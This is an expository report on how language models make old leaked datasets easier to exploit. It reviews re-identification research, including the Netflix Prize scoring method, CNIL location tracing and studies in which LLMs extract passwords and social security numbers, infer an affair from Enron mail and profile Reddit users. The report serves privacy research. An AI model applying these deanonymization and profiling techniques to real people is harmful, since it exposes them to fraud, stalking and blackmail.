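# Language models and the exploitation of old leaked datasets

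## Leaked data and what it takes to use it

A leaked dataset is a collection of records about people that has left its holder's control through theft, an accident or a release that the holder later regretted. Nobody can recall the copies, and many circulate for decades. The only protection left for most of the people in these datasets has been the labor it takes to read the records, join them to other records and work out what they mean. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work.

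The work needed to use leaked data depends on the leak. A customer table stolen from an online shop lists each customer's e-mail address, delivery address and orders, so anyone who opens it can tell who each row is about. They still have to read the rows, look for the same addresses in other stolen tables and notice which customers bought something they would rather keep quiet. A log of search queries may reveal far more than the shop's table, but if the search company replaced users' names with numbers before publishing it, as AOL did in 2006, the reader also has to work out who made the queries.

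A model's contribution therefore needs a different measure in each case. For the shop's table, the measure is how much more a model gets out of the records than ordinary software would, and at what expense. Database programs have joined tables on a shared e-mail address for decades, so a model may add very little when the tables are tidy. For the search log, the measure is how often a model names the right person and how often it names a wrong one.

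The distinction between named and nameless records is imprecise. People search for their own names and paste their résumés into search boxes, so a search history can identify its user even in a log without account names. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) used a model to discard such histories before its experiment on the AOL logs, because otherwise the test would have measured simple lookup. Conversely, a breached table may list only a throwaway e-mail address, which identifies an account but not a known person.

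### The main kinds of data

The most familiar leaked datasets are tables of customer records or passwords, which criminals already exploit in bulk. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes credential stuffing, in which attackers try leaked pairs of usernames and passwords on other services until they get into an account. The attackers don't need to understand anything about the account's owner or target a particular person.

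An infostealer log is a bundle of saved passwords, cookies and browsing data that malware copies from a single infected computer and sends off. It covers one person or household in far more detail than a typical breached table, which holds a few facts about each of many people. The victim is usually easy to identify because saved logins tend to include e-mail addresses.

Leaked archives of mail and documents also name people openly. They are hard to use because they are large and because a secret may be spread across several messages that each look harmless. The standard research example is the Enron collection, about half a million e-mails sent and received by 150 employees of the failed American energy company. Carlini's group used it as a stand-in for the private mail an intruder might find on a victim's machine.

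Some organizations deliberately publish datasets after removing the names, as AOL did with its search log. More recently, in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published Anthropic Interviewer, a set of 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. It includes 125 interviews with scientists, who describe their projects in detail when asked about their work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, soon traced some of those interviews to published papers.

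Another kind of data comes from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. Their files can cause trouble without leaking, because anyone can buy from them. In *Brokering Safety*, the legal scholars Sharma, Kadri and Adler describe abusers who find a victim in hiding with one search and a few dollars. Broker files also make it easy for someone working on a leak to look up the people in it.

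Exposed chatbot conversations are the newest kind of leaked data. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews disclosed that 302.ai, a service that passes its customers' requests on to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left 17.6 million files in cloud storage that anyone could open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files came to 22.72 terabytes, all but roughly half a terabyte of it images, video and audio. The rest included more than 144,000 chat logs. Some contained birth dates, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves. The files went offline after the researchers contacted the company, and the researchers found no sign that anyone malicious had copied them.

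Other leaks have exposed far more people. *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, published by 404 Media, reports that an independent security researcher said they had had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI. Chat histories are hard to classify because a user may give a full address in one conversation so that the chatbot can draft a letter, then describe an illness or a quarrel at work in the next without naming anyone. Anyone who has the whole history can link the illness or quarrel to the address.

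### Terms

A *direct identifier* is a value that identifies a person or an account by itself, such as the e-mail address in the shop's table. A *quasi-identifier* does not identify anyone by itself but narrows the possibilities when combined with others. Thousands of people share a birth date, for example, but very few of them also share a home town and an employer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) drew this line in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* when they disguised public profiles for a test. They deleted personal web addresses, social media handles and links to code repositories. They kept institutions, demographics, interests and even the names of people connected to the profile's owner, because they judged that none of these would identify the owner alone.

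Suppose a user in a search log looks up bus times in a small town, the rules on night shifts for hospital nurses and the price of insulin. Concluding that the user is probably a nurse with diabetes is *profiling*, which means working out traits from what a person wrote or did. Computer scientists also call this attribute inference. Someone could then compare the search record with the local hospital's staff page. The staff page would be *auxiliary data*, which is outside information, public or leaked, that is compared with a nameless record. If only one nurse fits, and that nurse is the user, the result is *re-identification*, or deanonymization, which means finding the real person behind a nameless record.

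*Linkage* means deciding that records in two datasets belong to the same person, for example because the same e-mail address appears in the shop's table and in a table stolen from a dating site. Someone can establish that two anonymous accounts have the same owner without knowing who the owner is.

Profiling and re-identification are easily confused because the first usually leads to the second. Lermen's group describes deanonymization as profiling a person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of re-identification with web search, likewise treats inferring attributes separately from the full process of finding a name. A model that correctly guesses a writer's city and occupation has shown that it can profile, but those two details may still fit a thousand people.

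### Practical obscurity

*Practical obscurity* is the protection people have when information about them exists but is too laborious to find or combine. The usual example is an old conviction in a paper file at a county courthouse. The file is public, but a curious neighbor would have to know which courthouse to visit, travel there and search an index that may be poor. In its dictionary entry *practical obscurity*, the Society of American Archivists lists travel, the passage of time and the limits of indexing as the barriers, and notes that putting records online lowers them.

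The term's standing in American law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The Federal Bureau of Investigation kept rap sheets, which summarized arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, on more than 24 million people. A television correspondent and a press freedom group used the Freedom of Information Act to request the parts of one man's sheet that were matters of public record. They could reasonably argue that little privacy was left to protect, since arrests and convictions are public events and court records usually document them.

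The Court ruled against them, holding that giving a private citizen's rap sheet to a third party could reasonably be expected to be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, even where each entry was public somewhere. It noted that 47 of the 50 states placed substantial restrictions on rap sheets while leaving records of the separate events open. On this view, compiling the records itself does the harm, and the law can preserve the difficulty of compiling them.

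The government could withhold the rap sheet it had compiled, whereas a leaked file is already available and often already compiled. *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2016) gives a definition of obscurity that is more useful here than the courthouse picture, because it covers the effort of understanding information as well as the effort of finding it. Half a million stolen e-mails may be easy to download, yet what they reveal can remain unknown because nobody is willing to read them. Most of the protection for old leaks has probably come from the effort needed to understand them.

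*The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) cites empirical research indicating that internet users rely on obscurity perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy. Few of them would put it that way, but someone who posts under an invented name for ten years assumes that no stranger will read all the posts and compare them with the staff pages of likely employers.

### Right names, wrong names and no name

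Claims about re-identification need at least two numbers. Suppose an attacker has the search histories of 100 people, all of whom belong to a professional network, and looks for each of them in the network's member list. The list is the *candidate pool*, the set of people among whom the attacker looks for a match. The attacker names 44 people, 40 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and abstains (declines to guess) on the other 56.

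*Precision* is the share of the attacker's named matches that are correct, here 40 out of 44, or about 91%. *Recall* is the share of matchable people whom the attacker names correctly, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. An attacker who abstains unless the evidence is very strong usually gains precision but loses recall. Either figure alone can be misleading. For example, an attacker who names only one person, correctly, has 100% precision but 1% recall.

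Both figures depend on the setting. Larger pools are harder because more people resemble the target by chance. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and almost never with 10,000. The *base rate*, the share of the searched-for people who have any match in the pool, matters just as much. Suppose only 10 of the 100 are members of the network. At the same recall, the attacker finds 4 of them, and if there are 4 false matches as before, half of the names are wrong. Tests often guarantee that every target has a match because this makes scoring easier, so their precision may be higher than a real attacker could expect.

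How much wrong names matter depends on whom they harm. Carlini and his coauthors argue that errors do little to deter a criminal who makes many attempts. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model made something up, the criminal loses a tenth of the proceeds. That seems right for break-ins, the case they had in mind. In re-identification, a mistake also harms the stranger who is blamed for someone else's searches.

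### What a model does with a leak

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions about a document it is given. Its most useful property for leaked data is that it can extract information regardless of layout. Older extraction software needs somebody to specify in advance what a password or an account number looks like, while a model can take a rambling e-mail and return the names, dates and debts in it as a table. An *embedding* is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can find the closest matches in a very large collection without comparing the texts word by word. In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues used embeddings to narrow about 89,000 accounts to the 100 nearest to a target, and a language model chose among those. An *LLM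 (large language model) agent* is a model that plans and carries out steps with tools such as web search and code. It can search for a phrase from an interview, open the results, discard the people who do not fit and search again.

A model can help someone exploit a leak even if the leak was not in its training data. Researchers have mostly studied a different danger, that a model will memorize personal data from its training text and later repeat it. Li reviewed more than 1,300 conference papers on privacy and language models, and 92% of them dealt with memorization and leakage, according to Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy*. Li considers it potentially more dangerous that people with no technical skill can now use models to gather and combine scattered facts. Deleting a leak from the training data would not prevent this, because the person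 using the model already has the file or can find the facts online.

A model can exploit leaked data without being cleverer than a person. Lermen's group judges that its models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognize, but investigators are expensive. Carlini's group observes that attackers have so far been able to study one valuable target closely or do something crude to millions, but almost never both. An ordinary person in a leaked file was safe from close study because nobody would spend a week on them.

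This report tests the claim that this safety is ending. If it is correct, models can do harm without any new insight, just by doing an investigator's work cheaply enough to repeat it for everyone in the file.

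## Identifying people before language models

Researchers could identify people in nameless records long before language models existed. A few quasi-identifiers are often enough because each one reduces the number of candidates. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves that number, so learning a person's sex provides roughly one bit. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out anyone alive, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion and the world has a little over 8 billion people.

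Rarer facts narrow down a person's identity more. A fact that holds for one person in 1,000 gives about 10 bits, because halving a crowd ten times shrinks it about a thousandfold. If the facts are unrelated, their bits add up. An American's sex gives 1 bit. A full birth date gives 14.8 bits, assuming that people live to 78 and so have 28,470 possible birth dates. A ZIP code (American postcode) would give another 15 bits if the same number of people lived in each of the country's roughly 33,000 ZIP codes. The total is 30.8 bits, more than the 28.3 needed to single out one of roughly 340 million Americans. A similar calculation in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a total of 29.7.

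Even when a ZIP code has fewer residents than possible combinations of sex and birth date, some residents share a combination while other combinations go unused. *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (2018) uses an average ZIP code of 9,330 people and 56,940 possible combinations. If birth dates are random, about 85% of those residents share their combination with no one else. In a ZIP code of 30,000 people, the share drops to 59%.

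### How many people are unique

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that ZIP code, sex and full birth date probably singled out 87% of Americans (*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, 2000). The share fell to 53% when she replaced the ZIP code with the town, and to 18% with the county.

Records without names can be linked to people if another list gives the same details next to a name. For $20, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many states were sharing hospital records that left out names but included ZIP code, birth date and sex. In 1997, Sweeney matched these two kinds of records to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts.

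The 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle could not fully explain the gap but suspected that it came from the 1990 data, whose ZIP code files gave ages only in five-year bands. Golle's estimates are safer to use because the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to check it.

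Golle also showed that far fewer people can be singled out when their birth dates are less precise. Sex, ZIP code and full date of birth together are unique for 63% of people. That share falls to 4.2% with only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2% with only the year. The typical person under 50 is one of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and birth year.

Data publishers can protect people by making a table *k-anonymous*, which means that every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k records. With k = 5, an attacker who knows a patient's ZIP code, sex and age can narrow the patient down to no fewer than five rows. The publisher does this by making values less precise, such as replacing birth dates with birth years, or by deleting them. But if all five patients have the same diagnosis, the attacker learns it without knowing which row is the patient's. The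 publisher also has to decide in advance which columns an outsider might know, which is feasible for a hospital table with few columns but much harder for a record of everything someone has bought or watched.

### Places, and the size of the crowd

In The Markup's *Your Location Is a Universal Identifier* (2022), the data scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye recalls a 2013 study in which four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. The places and times don't have to be sensitive. A home street at seven in the morning, an office at nine, a gym on Tuesday and a school gate on Friday would be enough to single out most people.

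The share of people whom a few location points can single out varies between datasets. In phone records from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that more points raised this only to about 80%. The share falls only slightly in larger populations. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that three points singled out 98% of people in a group of 100,000 and 93% in a group of a million.

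Other kinds of evidence become less accurate much faster as the candidate pool grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for predicting how fast. It predicts *correctness*, the share of people whom a technique matches to the right record when every target is in the pool. The formula's two adjustable numbers are the average number of bits the technique gets about each person and a measure of how unevenly people fall into common and rare combinations. An analyst fits both numbers to results from small pools and then calculates the result for a large one. For example, a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000.

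Rocher and colleagues predicted results for pools ten times larger than the ones they had measured. Their typical error was 5 percentage points for exact matching on fixed facts, such as demographics, and 10 points for methods that use noisy evidence, such as face recognition.

This unevenness can also make the 33-bit rule misleading. The rule treats everyone as equally distinctive, but a few very unusual people can raise the average number of bits without making anyone else easier to find. According to the formula, a technique that gets 40 bits on average could correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how much rare combinations contribute to the average.

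Forecasts for particular techniques differ just as widely. Rocher and colleagues estimate that one face recognition system could pick the right person out of 7.53 billion from a single photograph 62% of the time. A method for recognizing authors by their writing style did about as well as the face recognition system when both had to pick from 100 people, but its success rate fell quickly once the pool grew beyond somewhere between 100 and 1,000. The writing-style method was a 2010s-style neural network measured on only 500 authors, so the forecast does not establish how well a language model could identify someone from their posts.

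### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 the DVD rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly one in eight of its customers, for contestants to use. Netflix removed the names but kept the ratings and their dates. It told subscribers that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find them in the data, because the data was only a sample and the company had altered some of it.

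A film history contains nothing as identifying as a birth date. Thousands of people have rated any popular film, so no single rating identifies anyone, but a combination of ratings can. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) found that, for most subscribers, no one else in the dataset had a list of films that overlapped with theirs by more than half.

Suppose an attacker has chatted with a colleague about eight films and remembers roughly what the colleague thought of them and when they saw them. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program compares those eight memories with every record in the dataset and gives each record a score:

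$$\text{Score}=\sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|r_i-r'_i|/1.5}+e^{-|d_i-d'_i|/30}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of subscribers who rated film *i*, *r* and *d* are the rating and date that the attacker remembers, and *r′* and *d′* are the rating and date in the record. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus and absolute-value signs, but the score rewards closeness only if they are there.)

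The part in brackets measures how well the attacker's memory of a film matches the record. An exact rating and an exact date each earn 1 point. If the rating is one star off and the date is two weeks off, the film still earns about 1.14 of the 2 possible points. If the attacker is completely wrong about a film, the true record loses only that film's points and can still have the highest score.

The fraction in front of the brackets gives more weight to films with fewer ratings. A film that 200 subscribers have rated counts 2.3 times as much as one that 200,000 have rated. An obscure film is more useful than a blockbuster for identifying someone because almost no one else has seen it.

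To decide whether to name anyone, the program then divides the gap between the highest and second-highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If the result is 1.5 or less, the program reports no match. The rule matters because Netflix had left out seven of every eight customers, so the best score might belong to a stranger with similar tastes. To test the rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again. In most cases it correctly reported no match.

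The program could single out 99% of records from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, knowing six of eight films outside the 500 most popular was enough for 84%. Netflix's alterations to the data made no real difference. The pair found two acquaintances in the data, compared their published ratings with the originals, and found that at most 1 of 306 had changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

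These percentages come from simulated attackers, whose knowledge the researchers drew from the Netflix records. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings from a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, a number they kept small because of the site's terms of use. For two users, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best match, while for nearly all the others the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to arise by chance. One of the matched records contained ratings that suggested the person's politics and religion, which their public IMDb ratings did not reveal. Two matches are too few to estimate how often the attack would work, especially since nobody knows how many of the IMDb users were in the Netflix sample.

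The method does not involve understanding language, although researchers have since had an LLM agent repeat it. Once someone had written the program, trying it on another target took almost no effort, but finding out what that target had watched was still hard work.

### Location data from a broker

The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, encountered the same division of labor when its research lab tried to identify people in commercial location data. *WhereUAt* (Pialat, 2023) describes the project, which began in 2022. A data broker gave the lab a free sample of supposedly anonymous phone locations covering a week in October 2021. The sample had about 100 million rows and 5 million phone identifiers, of which roughly 800,000 had enough points to be useful. To check that the data was real, the team looked for a 20-kilometer race held in Paris that week and found phones moving along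 the route.

An ordinary clustering program grouped each phone's locations by time of day. A phone's usual location on nights and weekends was probably its owner's home, and its usual weekday location was probably their workplace. The team used OpenStreetMap, a free online map, to turn these locations into street addresses for all 800,000 phones.

The team then picked 20 phones at random and tried to identify their owners by hand. They searched telephone directories for names at the home addresses, then looked for those names on LinkedIn and company websites. In about a day they identified 7 of the 20, each with a home and a workplace that fitted the data. They could then follow those seven people through the week, including when they shopped and took their children to school. Some searches failed because the directory gave a neighbor's name or listed everyone in an apartment building. With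 only 20 phones, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

Data of this kind was dangerous even without language models, and removing the phone identifiers might not have made it safe. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, grouped unlabeled trips that probably belonged to the same person. Their program joined trips that started where another had just ended, looked for likely homes, and then merged groups that shared rarely visited places. The risk varied greatly between people, and those who often went where few others did tended to be the most exposed.

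But the CNIL's manual searches would have been hard to scale up. At 20 phones a day, one team would have needed about 40,000 days to work through all 800,000.

### Does de-identification work?

Some statisticians and privacy specialists never accepted that results like these had discredited de-identification, which means removing or altering identifying details before releasing data. They object that a record can be unique without being tied to a particular person. In 2012 Daniel Barth-Jones re-examined Sweeney's match for the governor and pointed out that many Cambridge residents were not on the voter list, so one of them could have had the same birth date, sex and ZIP code as the governor.

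Attacks have often identified far fewer people than the uniqueness figures suggest. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes how a researcher inferred drivers' home addresses from two months of their movements, looked the addresses up in the white pages and correctly named 9 of 172 drivers. In another study in the same survey, the best of seven leading algorithms re-identified only 20% of people.

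Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, argued that an attacker can calculate how likely a match is to be right. Their model learns from a sample how common each trait is and which traits tend to occur together, then estimates *p*, the chance that a random person has the whole combination. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n* − 1. If two other people share it, a match has a one-in-three chance of being right.

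"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" (2019) tested a statistical model that estimates the chance that a record is unique, meaning that only one person in the population matches it. The tests used 210 sets of records, some of which came from a Turkish population register that had leaked online in 2016. When the model gave a record more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong less than 7% of the time on average.

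The model gives a 77% chance that Sweeney, using three facts, identified the governor's record correctly. The remaining 23% chance of error supports Barth-Jones's objection. But if the hospital data had also listed the number of children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. Rocher and colleagues calculate that 15 such facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

Sweeney later ran a test with a better check on the answers. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 volunteers in a genome project had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that Sweeney's team named 241 of them. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct.

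Cheaper labor affects only part of this objection. If two people share every recorded fact, no amount of work on the record will tell them apart. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* found that matching photographs to genomes had a low success rate even when the researchers used people's actual traits instead of guessing them from the pictures, because the traits carried too few bits of information. But where one more fact would separate two candidates, finding it takes labor.

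Sceptics also argue that most demonstrations picked easy targets. In a 2011 systematic review, Khaled El Emam and colleagues found 14 attacks, only two of them on data de-identified to existing standards. Only one of those two involved health data, and it succeeded for about 1 record in 7,500. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes an example of careful preparation. Before releasing insurance claims for a prize competition, the team had an independent programmer write a program that simulated 10,000 attacks on the data, in which the attacker did not know whether the chosen patient was in the release.

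Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) reply to such arguments in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*. They concede that de-identification can discourage otherwise honest people from misusing data, for example employees who might be tempted to look up someone they know. But they argue that making a few columns less precise fails when a record holds hundreds or thousands of observations, such as the places or websites a person visited. They want data holders to prove that nobody can link the data to individuals, and they favor methods with mathematical guarantees, such as differential privacy.

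Both sides seem right about the data they have in mind. Replacing birth dates with birth years protects people however little an investigation costs, if the rest of the record is sparse. The protection shrinks if cheap labor lets attackers collect facts that the publisher assumed they could not know. Stolen data has usually not been de-identified, so El Emam's finding offers little reassurance to the people in it.

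The sceptics' remaining argument is that real attacks were rare. Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro argued in 2014 that de-identification works when done properly and that publicity about a few demonstrations had exaggerated the danger. Some critics of the four-point study thought it unrealistic that an attacker would know where a target had been at four different times. De Montjoye replied, "Have you been on social media at all?" in the interview with The Markup.

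Rocher and colleagues mention journalists who identified politicians in the browsing histories of 3 million Germans. Thieves have no reason to publish their successes, so any count of known attacks must be too low. Still, it is plausible that few people tried, because identifying each person took so much work.

This argument depends more than the sceptics' others on how much work an attacker has to do. Four points about a stranger may be available in public posts, but somebody has to read the posts to find them. The CNIL team could compute 800,000 home addresses by machine but had time to look up only 20 of them. If that last step becomes quick and easy, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence that future ones will be rare.

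Researchers have begun to measure directly how much effort it takes to identify people. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), people playing intruders tried to identify users in search data anonymized under the European Union's Digital Markets Act. The researchers recorded how long the intruders spent, including on searches that led nowhere, and how much text Google's Gemini model processed for them. They calculated the success rate for named targets out of everyone the intruders had looked for, including people for whom the intruders never suggested a match.

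## What models extract from leaked text, scans and tables

When a leak already names the people in it, a language model matters only if it extracts more from the records than ordinary software would. Researchers have looked for this difference in old archives of mail, scans and recordings, and in forum posts and tables.

A model could find more passwords, account numbers and other strings that somebody wrote down in one place. It could also infer facts that nobody wrote down, such as a love affair that is apparent only from hundreds of messages read together. Ordinary software has searched for strings for decades, with mixed results, but has never been very good at inferring facts.

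### Passwords and identity numbers

Companies use *data loss prevention* tools to catch confidential data before it leaves their networks. These scanners look for patterns, such as nine digits formatted like a US social security number, and for telltale words nearby. A thief can run the same kind of scanner on stolen mail, so Carlini and colleagues used one of Google's for comparison when they searched the Enron e-mails. The scanner found just over 300 passwords with a precision just under 70%, while a language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%. The model also did better on credit card and social security numbers, though it cost far more to run.

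Language models are particularly well suited to finding passwords. A credit card number has a fixed format, but a password can be almost anything, and often only the sentence around it identifies it. The totals are a poor guide to today's e-mail, because Enron's employees were writing around 2001, when people were more willing to e-mail each other passwords. Carlini's group advises readers to look only at the difference between the two methods.

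The scanner's performance also depended on the language of the mail. Carlini's group took 1,000 Enron documents, half of them containing a password, and translated them into other languages (the paper says ten but lists nine). The scanner did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found 21. The model's count varied by no more than 6% across the languages. People in Cairo or Dhaka don't write like translated American office mail, so the model may do worse on what they actually write. Still, speakers of languages that the scanners handled badly seem to have lost most of the extra protection this gave them.

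Scans had protected people too, because software has to convert a picture of a page to text before searching it. In March 2025 the U.S. government released 2,343 files about the assassination of President Kennedy, with 83,741 scanned pages of typing, handwriting and pictures. Carlini's group gave the page images to a model, which reported 767 different social security numbers. A manual check confirmed 708 of them, a precision of 92.3%. For comparison, the researchers converted the pages to text with Tesseract, a widely used program for reading scans, and ran a standard scanner on the text to find the numbers. Tesseract read only 369 of the numbers correctly, and the scanner recognized 142.

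The scanner relies on nearby words, so it missed numbers that Tesseract had read correctly. If Tesseract garbles the phrase "social security number", or puts it far from the nine digits it belongs to, the scanner doesn't report them. A model that works from the page image can match each number to its label. In one case, a model even read a number from a poor scan of untidy handwriting. Americans normally keep the same social security number for life, so a number on a decades-old form may still be useful to a fraudster.

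This comparison somewhat favors the model, because Carlini's group checked the older software against the numbers the model had found, so the test could not count any numbers the model missed. The model also refused to transcribe 1,067 of the page images. The 92.3% is therefore a solid measure of precision, but nobody knows the recall.

Newer studies tend to combine the two methods. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues studied 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The users had created public links to these chats, often without realizing that search engines would index them. The researchers first used fixed patterns to find e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar details. They then used a model to search the rest for details that follow no fixed pattern, such as an illness mentioned in passing or a hint about where someone lives, and to judge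 whether the details together could identify the user.

The process flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8%, as privacy risks. Details that identify the user made up about half of the disclosures and locations another 40%, while health and financial details made up only a few percent each. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter, so a thief who read only the beginning of each chat would miss most of them, but a model can read every chat in full. The process agreed with expert annotators only 77.5% of the time, which suggests that judging what a conversation reveals is harder than spotting a social security number. The 8% is therefore a rough estimate.

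*Chatbot Confessions* used patterns where they worked and a model for the rest, and a competent thief would probably do the same. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, searched for 66 types of personal data across several languages and many page layouts. It explains that patterns alone would not have been enough, because someone would have had to write and maintain rules for every combination. The researchers instead had a model pick out candidates and then checked them by hand.

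### Facts spread over many messages

To test inference, Carlini's group sorted the Enron mail into 150 overlapping collections, one for each employee, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the people each employee corresponded with. In one collection, the model correctly inferred that a married employee was having an affair with a coworker. It identified one correspondent as the likely wife because she and the employee discussed groceries and errands. Another correspondent exchanged flirtatious messages with the employee and arranged secret meetings. The model didn't need any one message to state that the employee was married and unfaithful, so a keyword search could easily have missed the affair.

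A blackmailer would want this kind of secret, but one striking example doesn't establish a success rate. Nobody knows how many other secrets in the archive the model missed, and no other model in the study could find this one reliably.

*Scout* (2025), a tool for digital investigators, also used language models on the Enron mail, first to summarize it and then to look for connections between people and for odd behavior. Its developers describe the results but don't score them.

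The Enron case also left behind recordings of business calls. Carlini's group ran a Google Gemini model on 680 of them, about 23 hours of audio. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company and a handful of remarks about illegal acts and secret codes. In one call, two people arranged for a power plant to shut down that night and asked its staff to invent a reason.

The results for images were weaker. The researchers had a model search a million random images from LAION, a public collection of five billion images from the web, for sensitive material. It flagged 210 as showing private financial information, but only 12 did, a precision of about 6%. Most of the others were stock photographs and pictures of mock credit cards. The model wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000, but real cases were so rare that false alarms still far outnumbered them.

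A member of Carlini's group let models examine 540 photos from the researcher's own phone. The models recovered relatives' identities, birth dates, addresses and professions from pictures of documents. They also worked out where the researcher had traveled and found medical information on an invoice. The trial had only one subject and was not scored, but it is closer than the LAION test to what a thief would find after breaking into someone's device or cloud storage.

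Carlini's group published these results in May 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it used. Newer models would probably do better on the same archives, especially on tasks such as finding the affair, where only the strongest model of the time succeeded. Precision on strings has less room to improve because it is already 95%.

### Working out traits from what people write

The affair involved one person, but researchers have measured profiling on hundreds of people at a time. Later studies build on *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which used 520 profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people post under invented names. The profiles contained 5,814 comments written between 2012 and 2016. The researchers read every profile and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship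 status, location and place of birth. They also noted how certain they were and how hard each attribute was to infer.

The team then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 scored highest, getting 85.5% of the attributes right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%) and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). It named the correct location 86.2% of the time without a list of options. In an invented example from the paper, someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that they live in Melbourne, where that maneuver is particularly common.

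Human readers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases. GPT-4 could do neither, yet it inferred many of the 51 attributes that the readers had worked out only from the forum's name. It also scored higher on attributes that the readers had to look up online (84.2%) than on somewhat easier ones that required only careful reasoning (77.9%). A model's training text already covers the local drink or festival that a human profiler would have to look up, so the model can quickly do the step that used to take an investigator the most time.

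GPT-4's score of 85.5% covers only about a quarter of the possible facts about these people (1,066 of 4,160, from eight attributes for each of 520 people), because the readers could not tell the rest with reasonable certainty. It does not count what a model claims about someone's income when the posts contain no hint of it. The team had also picked forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and nobody checked the readers' answers with the Reddit users.

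Other scoring choices can affect the results. A random guess about sex is right about half the time, and three guesses make it much easier to pick the right answer from a handful of income bands. Some studies count a location as correct if the model gets the country or region right but misses the town. A figure such as 85% is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same data, and is a poor estimate of how much a stranger could learn about a typical person.

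Staab's method gives a model all of a person's posts at once. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) thought long, rambling histories would need a more elaborate method. Their system, AutoProfiler, described in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divides the work among four LLM agents. One plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one infers attributes from them, and one removes duplicates and contradictions before the next batch. The system has no fixed list of attributes, so it can record a health problem or a family quarrel as well as an age.

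AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 attributes per person for 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the authors checked a sample of 1,000 attributes. They agreed with every attribute to which the system had given one of its two highest confidence ratings, about 98% of the total. But they did not know the truth about the users, so they could only judge whether the posts supported each attribute.

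To have better answers to check against, Du and colleagues used Twitter accounts with known owners and first masked the names, places, organizations and numbers in the tweets. Depending on the model and the group, 82% to 91% of the inferred attributes were right. People checked the results for researchers and doctoral students against their public web pages. For public figures, another copy of GPT-4 checked each attribute against information about the person from its training, so the same gaps in that information could affect both the inferences and the marking.

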